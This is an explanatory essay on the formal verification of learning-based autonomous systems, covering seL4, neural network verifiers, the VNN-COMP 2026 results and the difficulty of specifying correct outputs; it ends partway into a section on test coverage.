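# Functional correctness of learning-based autonomous systems and the limits of current verification tools

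## What does it mean to verify that an autonomous system does the right thing?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that receives a goal from people and decides for itself how to reach it, with little human intervention and in surroundings that nobody can fully predict. Driverless cars and submersibles that survey the seabed alone are examples. A robot arm on an assembly line usually is not autonomous, because engineers control its surroundings tightly enough to foresee everything it will do. Verification means determining whether a system meets a set of requirements. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues use the terms this way in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024), and point out that autonomous systems meet too many situations to test them all.

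In October 2019 the Computing Community Consortium, a US body that promotes computing research, sponsored a workshop on how to gain justified confidence in autonomous systems. Signe Redfield's slides from the US Naval Research Laboratory, *Assuring Autonomy for Defense Systems*, divided what defence has to verify into safety, security and functionality. Safety covers harm to the robot, its operator, bystanders and the environment. *Panel Summaries and Notes*, by Humphrey, Shrobe and colleagues at the same workshop, defined a secure system as one that behaves as designed even under attack. Functionality is whether the system does its job. Redfield wrote that the formal verification community has a known process for security and for some aspects of safety, but that functionality is a critical problem "not typically addressed by current verification tools", especially for systems that learn.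 Redfield added that defence, where mistakes can be catastrophic, needs more certainty about function in some cases and can accept less in others.

This claim is one line in a set of working notes, and the slides include no survey of tools to support it. It is the expert judgement of Redfield, who had by then worked on autonomy for the Navy for 17 years and had co-founded the technical committee on the subject at IEEE, the engineers' professional body. In 2014, researchers in that community had listed 26 open challenges in verifying autonomous systems. Redfield reported that new challenges, including deep learning, were appearing faster than researchers were solving the old ones.

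Functionality needs its own heading because a system can pass most safety checks and still be useless. A robot that never moves, for example, doesn't break objects or run into people.

### Three questions about a cup

Redfield broke functionality down into three questions and illustrated each with a robot and a cup.

"Can it do the right thing?" asks about capability, for example whether a robot can pick up a cup at all. At this stage engineers evaluate individual behaviours, such as reaching and gripping, and how well they work together. If the hand cannot close around a cup, there is no point in evaluating further.

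Whether an autonomous system does the right thing depends on its decisions, such as which cup a robot picks up. Engineers now have to evaluate the system as a whole, because a robot with a perfect hand still fails if its decision logic directs the hand to the wrong cup.

The question "What is the right thing, anyway?" is about the task itself, such as whether the robot should be picking up a cup. A robot may follow its instructions perfectly and still do the wrong thing because the people who wrote them did not understand what they needed. Redfield considered this particularly problematic for autonomous systems.

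Engineers usually distinguish verification, which checks a system against its stated requirements, from validation, which checks the requirements, and later the finished product, against what the user needs. Deciding what the right thing is therefore belongs to validation, while checking whether the system can do it and does do it belongs to verification. Suppose a robot is required to clear the nearest red cup from the table. If it does so every time, it passes verification. But if its owner was still drinking from that cup, it fails validation, and more checking against the same requirement would not have exposed the fault.

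Redfield nevertheless put all three questions under verification. It makes sense to keep them together because nobody can check whether the robot picks the right cup until somebody has said which cup is right. The programmer of a conventional program has usually had to decide that before writing the code, but when a robot has learned from examples, nobody may ever have settled it in words.

### How a proof about ordinary software works

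Formal verification means proving mathematically, usually with the help of software, that a system meets a stated property for every allowed input. A specification states what the system must do. Often the proof is about a model, a mathematical description of the system and sometimes of its surroundings. Leahy and colleagues note that engineers often use a model because the real system is too complex to verify directly. Because a model leaves things out, a proof about it holds for the real system only as far as the model is accurate in the respects that matter.

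Sorting is a small enough task to show the whole procedure. A routine takes a list of numbers and should return them in ascending order. Here is a plausible specification:

- For every input list, the routine finishes without crashing.
- In the output, no item is larger than the one after it.

Now consider a routine that ignores its input and always returns an empty list. It never crashes. Its output is always in order, since an empty list has no two items that could be out of order. A verifier would report both properties as proved, and the report would be true. The routine is still wrong, because the specification left out a third requirement:

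- The output contains the same items as the input, each the same number of times.

The list (3, 1, 2) is a counterexample to this requirement, meaning an input for which the property fails, because the routine returns nothing when it should return three numbers. The requirement also has to specify how many times each number appears, because otherwise a routine that turns (2, 2, 1) into (1, 2) would pass despite losing a 2.

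The first two requirements are safety properties. A safety property requires that a specified bad thing never happens, here a crash or a pair of items in the wrong order. All three requirements together give functional correctness, which means that the routine produces the right output for its task.

A sorting routine can be proved to return its items in order, to neither lose nor add any, and to finish. One such routine returns an empty list unchanged. Given a longer list, it sets the first item aside, sorts the rest by the same method, and inserts the item just before the first element that is at least as large, or at the end if there is none. The routine is correct for the empty list. If it is correct for every list of *n* items, then given *n* + 1 items, it correctly sorts the *n* that remain after the first is set aside. Inserting the first item keeps the list in order, because everything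 before it is smaller and everything after it is at least as large. The insertion adds the item once and removes nothing, so the contents are right. The routine must also finish, because each call works on a shorter list than the one before. It is therefore correct for lists of one item, then two, and so on, so the proof covers infinitely many lists, which no amount of testing could do.

Tools that check such proofs usually break a program into small steps. For each step, the prover states a precondition and a postcondition, and shows that if the precondition holds before the step, the postcondition holds after it. Computer scientists call this reasoning Hoare logic.

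A verifier is sound if whatever it reports as proved is true. A tool that tested a routine on every list of up to ten small numbers and then reported it correct would be unsound, since the routine might fail on a list of eleven. A sound tool may still run out of time and give no answer. Soundness also doesn't protect against a weak specification. A sound verifier would approve the empty-list routine if the user forgot the third requirement.

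### The seL4 kernel

For a long time, functional proofs covered little more than small programs of this kind. Expectations changed when Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, reported the first formal proof of functional correctness for a complete, general-purpose operating system kernel. The kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full access to the hardware, so a fault in it can bring down everything else. seL4 has 8,700 lines of C code and 600 lines of assembler, the low-level language closest to the machine.

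The proof connects three descriptions of the same kernel. The abstract specification describes what the kernel does for every operation a user can request, but not how. The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms, and the C code is what runs. For example, in the abstract specification, the scheduler, which chooses the program to run next, may pick any program that is ready to run or let the machine idle. The executable specification fixes a rule based on priorities and turns, which the C code implements as operations on queues.

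Klein and colleagues then proved refinement, which means that every behavior of the more detailed description is allowed by the more abstract one. They defined a relation between the states of the two descriptions. They then showed that, from related states, every step of the detailed description has a matching step in the abstract one, and that the resulting states are also related. It follows that the descriptions match over any run of the kernel, however long. The C code refines the executable specification, which refines the abstract one, so the C code also refines the abstract specification.

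The result implies many safety properties. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel cannot crash, enter an infinite loop or follow an invalid memory reference. The main theorem is much stronger than a list of such properties because it specifies what the kernel does in every situation.

Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which 11 were specific to seL4 and the rest went into research and reusable tools. Ordinary use and a port to another processor had exposed 16 defects in the C code before verification began in earnest, and verification found another 144. Most were typing errors, misreadings of the specification or updates that had not been made everywhere, but many could crash the kernel or open a security hole.

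The record since then supports the method. The seL4 project reports no functional correctness defect in verified code in more than 15 years of tests and deployment. Good programming alone would not explain this record, because over the same period the developers did find small defects in every class of the kernel's code that the proof left out, including the start-up code and the places where the proof relied on assumptions about the hardware and compiler.

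The proof assumes that the hardware works and that the handwritten assembler is correct. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* adds that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain, however much more is proved, and that people have to check them by other means. Klein and colleagues also concede that the proof does not guarantee that the specification describes what the user expects, so the project still tests verified code to find out whether the specification matches what the developers intended. Redfield's question about what the right thing is remains open even for a kernel as thoroughly verified as seL4, though it now concerns a specification one third the size of the code.

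### What a learned component lacks

Three conditions made the seL4 proof possible. The team had a complete specification, which took only about four person-months to write because a kernel's designers can decide what each operation should do. The program's logic was readable, so people could work out why each function was correct and state the more than 150 facts about the kernel's data on which the proof depends. The environment was also bounded, since programs can reach the kernel only through a fixed set of requests, faults and interrupts, so the model could cover any program behavior, including malicious behavior.

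A learned component is a system part whose behaviour comes from training on data. It is usually a neural network, which uses a large set of numerical weights to turn an input, such as a camera image, into an output, such as a label or a steering command. A learned component typically meets none of the three conditions.

- It lacks a complete specification, because its developers supplied examples of right answers in place of a rule that defines them.
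- It lacks readable logic, because its behaviour lies in numbers that no person wrote and few can interpret.
- It lacks a bounded environment, because its inputs come from an open world that, as Leahy and colleagues stress, contains things the designers never thought to model.

*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) compares two tiny networks to illustrate readable logic. Each has two inputs, three internal units and one output. The first has weights of 0, 1 and −1, and a reader can establish with pencil and paper that it computes max(*x*₁ − *x*₂, 0) + *x*₂, which is the larger of the two inputs. The second has the same structure but weights such as 0.33 and 1.13. It returns 3.049 for the inputs (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). These results suggest that it computes the larger number with a small error, but it returns 10.853 for (10, 0).

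Suppose the specification is that, for two inputs between 0 and 100, the output must be within 0.25 of the larger input. Bollig's three sample inputs all pass, but (10, 0) is a counterexample. Reading the weights gives little warning of it, but a verifier could find it because the specification can be written in one line. Software can therefore make up for some of the difficulty of reading the weights, at least in small networks, but it can't supply a missing specification in the same way. Bollig gives the example of an image classifier for animals. It is extremely hard to define mathematically when a picture shows a dog, and anyone who managed it would probably no longer need the network.

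Conventional measures of test thoroughness fail for a related reason. Aviation standards require developers to show that their tests have exercised the program's code. Humphrey and colleagues note that a single test can meet such a requirement for a neural network while revealing almost nothing about whether it classifies inputs correctly. The code that runs a network is a short series of multiplications and additions that any input will exercise, but the difference between a good network and a bad one is in the weights.

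### The goal and the 2019 claim

Functional correctness was a goal of the US defence establishment as well as of academic researchers. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, was already running its *Assured Autonomy* programme at the time of the 2019 workshop. The programme aimed to create technology for what DARPA called continual assurance, defined as "assurance of the safety and functional correctness of the system", given provisionally at design time and then monitored, updated and evaluated as the system and its environment change. This definition applies to vehicles and other physical systems with learned components. DARPA was therefore asking for assurance of functional correctness, which, in Redfield's judgement, the tools did not typically provide.

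Specialists still describe the problem in similar terms. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), the final report of the workshop series, called the lack of actionable and unambiguous requirements a significant bottleneck for verification. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes a persistent "specification bottleneck". *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) considers the assurance of autonomous systems unresolved, though it draws on discussions held in 2024. Redfield has led work on an IEEE guide to verifying autonomous systems, which *Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Redfield, Mullins and colleagues, 2026) describes as approaching completion after six years.

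These statements by people who work on the problem show that it is still open, but not how much of it the tools now cover. Redfield's claim was about what tools *typically* address, so a functional proof for one network would not refute it, and neither would a faster tool for proving the same narrow properties. The claim to test against the evidence of 2026 is therefore that when a verifier reports success on a learned component, the property it has proved is usually not enough to show that the component does its job.

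## What do today's neural network verifiers prove?

Judging that claim requires knowing which properties the tools prove. A neural network verifier takes a trained network and a property, and tries either to prove that the network has the property or to find an input that breaks it. Most queries have the same form. The user chooses a set *X* of inputs and a set *Y* of acceptable outputs, and the verifier tries to settle whether

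> for every input *x* in *X*, the output *f*(*x*) lies in *Y*,

where *f* is the function that the network computes. For a network that steers a car, *X* might be every combination of speed and distance within certain ranges, and *Y* every steering angle below 10 degrees. The tools search for a counterexample, here an input in *X* whose output lies outside *Y*. A proof that none exists is a proof of the property.

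A verifier may also return "unknown". It is complete if it proves every property that is true. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that completeness is of little use without soundness. A program that searches for counterexamples and reports "proved" whenever it finds none is complete, because it never misses a true property, but it is not sound.

### Local robustness

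The most common query is about local robustness, which means that a network's answer stays the same for all inputs within a set distance of one given input. An image classifier gives every possible label a score and picks the label with the highest. Let *x*\* be a given image and *c* the label that the network gives it. The query is then whether

> for every *x* with ‖*x* − *x*\*‖∞ ≤ ε, *f*<sub>c</sub>(*x*) ≥ *f*<sub>i</sub>(*x*) for every label *i*.

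Here *f*<sub>i</sub>(*x*) is the score of label *i*, and ‖*x* − *x*\*‖∞ is the largest change to any single number in the image. All the numbers may change at once, but none by more than ε.

Each photograph in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers on a scale from 0 to 255. If ε is 1/255 of the scale, each number can stay the same or move one step up or down. That allows about 10<sup>1,466</sup> different images around a single photograph, too many to test one by one. A proof covers all of them, as well as the fractional values in between.

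Similar formulas can express other properties. Bollig writes one for equivalence, which holds if two networks give the same label for every input in *X*. An engineer with a proof of equivalence could safely replace a large network with a smaller one, at least for inputs in *X*.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Most of the networks that verifiers handle consist largely of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero, so ReLU(*z*) = max(*z*, 0). Consider a network with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between −1 and 1:

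- *h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂)
- *h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂)
- *y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂

The property to prove is that *y* is at most 3.

The simplest method, interval arithmetic, computes a range for each quantity in turn. The sum *x*₁ + *x*₂ lies between −2 and 2, so *h*₁ lies between 0 and 2. The same goes for *h*₂, so *y* lies between 0 and 4. This range is correct but too wide to answer the question. No input produces 4, because *h*₁ reaches 2 only when *x*₂ is 1, and *h*₂ reaches 2 only when *x*₂ is −1. The range includes 4 because the method bounds *h*₁ and *h*₂ separately, without accounting for their shared inputs.

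Splitting on the sign of *x*₂ restores part of it. If *x*₂ is between 0 and 1, then *x*₁ + *x*₂ is at most 2 and *x*₁ − *x*₂ is at most 1, so *y* is at most 3. If *x*₂ is between −1 and 0, the two limits swap, and *y* is again at most 3. These two cases cover every input, which proves the property.

### Linear bounds and branching

Linear bound propagation gets the same result without a split. It bounds each unit by a linear formula in the inputs instead of by two fixed numbers. For *z* between −2 and 2, the graph of ReLU(*z*) never rises above the straight line joining its endpoints, which is *z*/2 + 1. So *h*₁ is at most (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2 + 1, and *h*₂ is at most (*x*₁ − *x*₂)/2 + 1. Adding these bounds cancels *x*₂ and gives *y* ≤ *x*₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

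It is also true that *y* is at most 2, but proving this takes more work. Linear bounds alone prove only that *y* is at most 3. Cutting the range of *x*₂ into strips of width *w* lowers the interval bound to 2 + *w*, which stays above 2 however thin the strips are. The verifier can prove the bound of 2 by splitting on the ReLUs, treating their active and inactive states as separate cases. A ReLU is active when its input is positive or zero and inactive when its input is negative. It is linear in either state, so the verifier can replace it with an exact linear formula.

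- If *x*₁ + *x*₂ is negative, *h*₁ is 0 and *y* equals *h*₂, which is at most 2. This case is finished.
- If *x*₁ + *x*₂ is positive or zero, *h*₁ equals *x*₁ + *x*₂, but the best linear bound on *y* is still 3. The verifier has to split again, on *h*₂.
  - If *x*₁ − *x*₂ is positive or zero, *y* equals 2*x*₁, which is at most 2.
  - If *x*₁ − *x*₂ is negative, *y* equals *x*₁ + *x*₂, which is also at most 2.

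This procedure is called branch and bound. The verifier computes a bound, stops if the bound proves the property, and otherwise splits the problem and repeats. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) described earlier verifiers as forms of branch and bound that create one subproblem for each state of a chosen ReLU.

The leading verifier, alpha-beta-CROWN, is developed by a team led from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. It combines linear bounds with branch and bound and works on many subproblems at once on a graphics processor. The "alpha" stands for adjustable slopes. Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 stays on or below the ReLU, so each is a valid lower bound, and the tool searches for the slopes that give the tightest result.

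The "beta" is a multiplier, β, that the tool uses to account for the splits. In the first case above, *x*₁ + *x*₂ is negative, so −β(*x*₁ + *x*₂) is positive for any positive β. Adding this term to an upper bound therefore keeps the bound valid in that case. The term is negative in the part of the square that the split has ruled out, so a bound that was too high only because of that part may come down. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) proves that every β of zero or more gives a valid bound, so the tool can search these values for one that gives a lower bound, without calling a slower solver for each subproblem.

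Branching makes a large practical difference. In the 2026 competition described below, the entrant SuperSimple searched for counterexamples and then tried linear bounds with adjustable slopes, but did not branch. On a set of small collision-avoidance networks, it proved 54 properties, while alpha-beta-CROWN proved 139.

### Why the exact problem is hard

A network with *n* ReLUs has up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations of active and inactive units. The example above has four, but a network with 300 ReLUs could have about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>. Good bounds can let a verifier rule out most combinations without checking each one, but this is not guaranteed.

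*Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz and colleagues, introduced an early verifier of the same name that kept a trial value for every quantity in the network and repaired violated ReLUs one at a time. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes the algorithm, which splits a ReLU into its two cases only after repairing it more than a fixed number of times. Katz and colleagues proved several properties of networks that were intended for use on aircraft and had 300 ReLUs each. They also argued that verifying even simple properties is NP-complete.

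A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. It is NP-complete if, in addition, a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. The problem here is to decide whether a counterexample exists. The proof that it is NP-complete has two parts.

The first part shows that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues proposed guessing an input and checking it, but that leaves open whether the input might need too many digits to write down. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) avoids this problem by guessing the state of each ReLU instead. Once the states are fixed, only linear equations and inequalities remain, which computers can solve quickly.

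The second part translates a known NP-complete problem into a network, such as deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, and the network's output reaches a given threshold only if the formula is true. A second output detects any input that is neither 0 nor 1. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) also found and repaired flaws in the original version of this part, but reports no reason to doubt the conclusion.

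Although the problem is NP-complete, Bollig shows that a computer can in principle always decide such queries for ReLU networks by translating the network and the property into a single formula of linear arithmetic. NP-completeness concerns the worst case. Many networks are much easier to verify, but we have to run the tools to find out how much easier.

### The 2026 competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has taken place every year since 2020. The organisers run each tool on cloud machines of equal cost. In 2025 they ranked seven tools on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools and 24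 regular benchmarks with 3,373 instances, plus 6 extended benchmarks with 245. Each instance is one network with one property and a time limit.

A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and nothing for "unknown" or running out of time. It loses 150 points for a wrong answer, so one mistake cancels 15 successes. The organisers then scale the results so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. The regular track ended as follows, with a maximum possible score of 2,400:

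| Rank | Tool | Score | Instances solved | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alpha-beta-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 1 |
| 7 | Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 0 |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 |
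| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 10 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 58 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 2 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 | 955 |

Alpha-beta-CROWN, which had also won in 2025, solved 94% of the regular instances and all 245 extended ones. Vibecheck, which an AI coding tool wrote in two months, finished close behind. The wrong answers include invalid or missing counterexamples as well as false proofs. Agate's developer attributes its poor result partly to a late bug that spoiled its counterexamples. On a benchmark of sentence classifiers, NeuralSAT solved 963 of 1,080 instances but scored zero because of the penalty for getting 86 others wrong.

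The networks range from about a hundred parameters to the 138 million of VGGNet-16, an image classifier. Size is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGGNet-16, although some of them allow changes to only a single pixel. The same tool settled only 123 of 200 queries about two vision transformers, a more complex kind of image network, even though the benchmark's designers deliberately kept both shallow and narrow.

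Progress is clearest on the collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues studied. Verifying one property originally took from seconds to days, and some attempts never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 instances with a limit of about two minutes per instance.

### Which properties the tools settle

The regular benchmarks fall into groups according to what their properties require. The last three columns give alpha-beta-CROWN's results.

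| Kind of property | Benchmarks | Instances | Proved | Refuted | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 11 | 2,227 | 1,100 | 921 | 206 |
| Control | 4 | 338 | 272 | 66 | 0 |
| Other limits specific to a task | 4 | 346 | 309 | 35 | 2 |
| Tests of the verifiers themselves | 4 | 312 | 180 | 131 | 1 |
| Malware classification (no published description) | 1 | 150 | 121 | 29 | 0 |

Two thirds of the instances concern robustness. Eight of the 11 robustness benchmarks test small changes to the pixels of an image, and the other three test more realistic changes. One covers camera movements of up to a hundredth of a millimetre or rotations of a fraction of a degree. Another tests whether a classifier gives the same answer throughout a region that contains a sentence a chatbot might receive and rewordings of it with the same meaning.

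The control benchmarks cover collision avoidance, an aircraft that taxis by camera, the stability of a small drone, and certificates that a controlled system stays within safe limits. Alpha-beta-CROWN settled all of these instances. The networks are mostly small and have between two and six inputs, which makes splitting the input space practical. An image classifier can have thousands of inputs. All but three of the instances that Alpha-beta-CROWN failed to settle were robustness problems.

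The remaining task-specific benchmarks require, for example, that a network's plan for a power grid keep lines and generators within their limits, up to a tolerance. A few of the queries come close to functional correctness. One example involves a learned index, a network that predicts where a database has stored a record. The correct location for each key is already known, so the query can require that the prediction error stay below a bound.

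No benchmark in the regular track compares two networks, although the taxiing benchmark compares a network with a set of linear formulas. The extended track has a benchmark of 50 instances that, judging by its name, tests whether pairs of collision-avoidance networks are equivalent. It uses VNN-LIB 2.0, a query language new in 2026 that can refer to several networks in one query.

The solved share of 94% depends on the choice of benchmarks, so it does not show that verifiers can settle 94% of the questions an engineer might ask. Tool developers vote on which benchmarks enter the regular track, and the winning team proposed seven of the 24, one of them with outside collaborators. Nearly a third of all instances come from the sentence benchmark, whose networks have only about 4,000 parameters. Without it, the winner's share falls to 91%. But several designers deliberately removed easy instances,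 which lowers the share.

One benchmark gives results for whole networks instead of selected queries. Its designers trained image classifiers to be robust and ran alpha-beta-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. The best CIFAR-10 network for changes of up to 2/255 labelled 83.5% of the images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, the tool also proved that no such change would alter the correct label. When the same architecture was trained for the stronger guarantee of tolerating changes of up to 8/255, the figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%.

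### Who checks the proofs?

The competition checks counterexamples by running the network on them, but it does not check proofs. A "proved" answer counts as correct unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox, for instance, samples a network's outputs and searches for extreme values. Its developer describes its "proved" answers as unsound, yet the tool earned full marks on two benchmarks.

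ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties of the vision transformers, while no other tool reported more than 123. ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere, and a false proof would be hard to expose here because the benchmark's designers had already removed most images with counterexamples. All 200 proofs may be correct, but the score is weak evidence that they are.

Two benchmarks address the problem directly. One encodes logical formulas as networks, as described above, so the organisers know every answer in advance. The other contains counterexamples placed where ordinary searches are unlikely to find them. Alpha-beta-CROWN's only wrong answer was on the second. In the longer term, Ladner and colleagues want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

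### Rounding errors

The proofs above treat numbers as exact, but computers store most numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of digits, and round after each operation. In 32-bit single precision, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. Subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0, although the correct answer is 1. Doing the subtraction before adding the 1 gives the correct answer, so the result depends on the order of the operations.

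*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) warned that rounding, in either the verifier or the network, can invalidate a guarantee. Many verifiers now allow for their own rounding. Szász and colleagues argue that this leaves the network's rounding unaddressed, because these tools still prove properties of an ideal network with exact arithmetic. Rounding in the network that runs in a vehicle depends on the order in which it adds numbers. That order depends on the hardware and software, and may vary from one run to the next.

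Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds are sound for the deployed network if the verifier performs operations in the same fixed order, with the same precision and rounding. If the order is unknown or varies, the network's actual output may fall outside the computed bounds. In 2025 they knew of no verifier that was sound in this case. Work on the problem continues, for example in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026).

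Rounding is unlikely to change the label an ordinary network assigns if the top score leads by a wide margin. A change is more likely when two scores are almost equal, or when somebody has built the network to behave differently on different machines. A defence ministry buying a network from a supplier would have to consider both possibilities.

Rounding also complicates the competition. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples whose inputs fell outside the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another got credit for refuting it. Since 2026, a counterexample's input has had to meet the specification exactly. The organisers run the network on that input with a fixed version of the software and check the output. If the output violates the property exactly, they accept the counterexample, and any tool that reported a proof loses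 points. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets full points, but tools that reported a proof are not penalised.

Contradictory answers can therefore both count as correct, and this appears to have happened in the published results. On an adaptive cruise control benchmark with 50 instances, alpha-beta-CROWN proved 34 properties and refuted the other 16, while PyRAT refuted 17. At least one property must count as both proved and refuted, and neither tool received a penalty. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise, since the software that runs the check also rounds its numbers.

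### A successful proof in plain words

A sound verifier can prove that a drone controller's output stays within limits the user entered for every combination of position, speed and angle in the ranges the user entered. The proof assumes that the drone's computer does arithmetic the way the verifier models it, and it doesn't cover states outside those ranges.

For an image classifier, the usual proof shows that the network will still classify one particular photograph of a truck, for example, as "truck" if no colour value changes by more than a set amount. The proof does not cover a photograph of the same truck taken from one step to the left. If the network had misclassified the truck as a ship, the same kind of proof could have shown that the label would stay "ship" under the same changes.

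## Why is it so hard to state what the correct output is?

A proof that a label will not change is of little use if the label is wrong. To show that an image classifier does its job, an engineer would have to prove that

> *f*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) for every input *x* in *D*,

where *f* is the network, *g* gives the true answer, and *D* is the set of inputs that the network will meet in use. A verifier can work with *f*, because the weights define it completely. Nobody has an equally exact definition of *g* or *D* for a task like spotting pedestrians.

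Computer scientists call a source of correct outputs an oracle. The three requirements for the sorting routine can serve as one, because they determine whether any output is right. For the question "Is there a pedestrian in this image?", the oracle is a person who looks at the image. People can label a million images, and developers train networks on the results. But a proof about every possible image needs a rule that also covers the images nobody has looked at. The rule would have to distinguish a child half hidden by a parked car from a picture of a child on the side of a bus, using only pixel values.

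As with Bollig's dog pictures, anyone who could write such a rule could run it in place of the network. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) write in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that engineers use machine learning in safety-critical systems partly because they cannot program the function themselves.

For some networks, the correct output is known because the network replaces a calculation that already works. The collision-avoidance networks replace a large lookup table, and a learned index predicts locations that the database already records. In such cases *g* exists, and engineers use a network because it is smaller or faster.

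In perception tasks, even people can't always supply the correct output. Bensalem and colleagues point out that two people may label the same image differently, which leaves an error that training cannot remove. A specification has to settle, for example, whether someone pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist.

The set *D* is no easier to define. Almost every combination of pixel values looks like static, and it makes no sense to ask whether static contains a pedestrian. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, argue that a specification should cover only the inputs a network will encounter, but that in most cases nobody can define this set precisely. The usual approximation is a collection of small regions, one around each training example.

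### What local robustness puts in place of the true answer

For inputs such as images or text, specifying what a network should do is "often impractical—if not impossible", according to *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025). Local robustness, however, needs no formula for *g*. The user supplies an image and a distance, so the same query works for road signs and tumours. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* attributes the popularity of robustness partly to this generality.

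A robustness query replaces *g*(*x*) with one fixed answer for the whole region around a sample *x*\*, either the network's own output for *x*\* or a human label. If the network's output is used, a classifier that labels every image "truck" passes every query, however large the region. With human labels, it passes only on images of trucks, which make up a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test set.

Human labels are better, but using them requires assuming that the true answer is the same for every input within ε of the labelled one. This assumption is safe when ε is tiny, but the proof then covers very little of the input space. The assumption may be false when ε is large.

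Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed how badly it can fail. They studied a classifier of handwritten digits with a certified accuracy of 87%, meaning that for 87% of the test images, the network was guaranteed to return the original image's correct digit even if every pixel changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then looked for changes within this limit that would turn one digit into another. Their program searched the dataset for the closest image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and used it to alter the original. They also altered some images by hand.

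A group of people then identified the digit in each altered image. An alteration counted as successful if about 70% of them agreed on a new digit, as they did for 37% of the program's images and 88% of the handmade ones. The network agreed with the people on only 60% of the program's images and 12% of the handmade ones. The proof of robustness had guaranteed a wrong answer for most of the handmade images.

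A limit of 0.4 is large compared with the CIFAR-10 proofs described earlier, which allow changes of at most 8/255, or about 0.03. Changes that small will rarely turn a truck into a ship. Tramèr and colleagues used digits because no other image task had networks that could withstand changes as large as 0.4. Their result shows that engineers cannot ensure correctness by requiring robustness at a larger ε, but it doesn't discredit proofs at small distances.

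### Why a correct classifier has to fail somewhere

A correct classifier must change its answer somewhere, or it could not tell trucks from ships. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that any classifier, even a perfect one, fails robustness somewhere if it takes real numbers as inputs and gives at least two different answers, however small ε is. A straight line from an input it calls a truck to one it calls a ship can be divided into steps shorter than ε. The answer must change during at least one of these steps, and the inputs before and after that step violate robustness.

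Izza and Marques-Silva illustrate the problem with a single-input classifier trained on five examples: 0, 0.3 and 0.4 belong to class 0, while 0.7 and 1 belong to class 1. The classifier gets all five right and switches class at about 0.695, so a robustness query at 0.7 with ε = 0.01 fails. Whether this is a fault depends on where the true boundary lies, which the five examples do not determine.

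Izza and Marques-Silva go too far in concluding that efforts to certify robustness are futile, because they treat every combination of input values as possible, including images halfway between a truck and a ship. If no such image ever reaches the camera, a classifier could be both correct and robust on all of *D*. But engineers would need to define *D* to prove it.

Comparing images pixel by pixel is a poor guide to meaning. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, then added random noise of the same total size as that change to the original. The goldfinch was still recognisable under the noise. They also prove that finding an ideal distance, under which any two images with the same true label are closer together than any two with different labels, is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Such a distance would make it possible to classify every image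 perfectly with one labelled example per class, by picking the label of the nearest example.

### Why test coverage does not help

Measures of test coverage do not establish the correct output either. Code coverage fails because, as Humphrey and colleagues noted, a single test can satisfy it.

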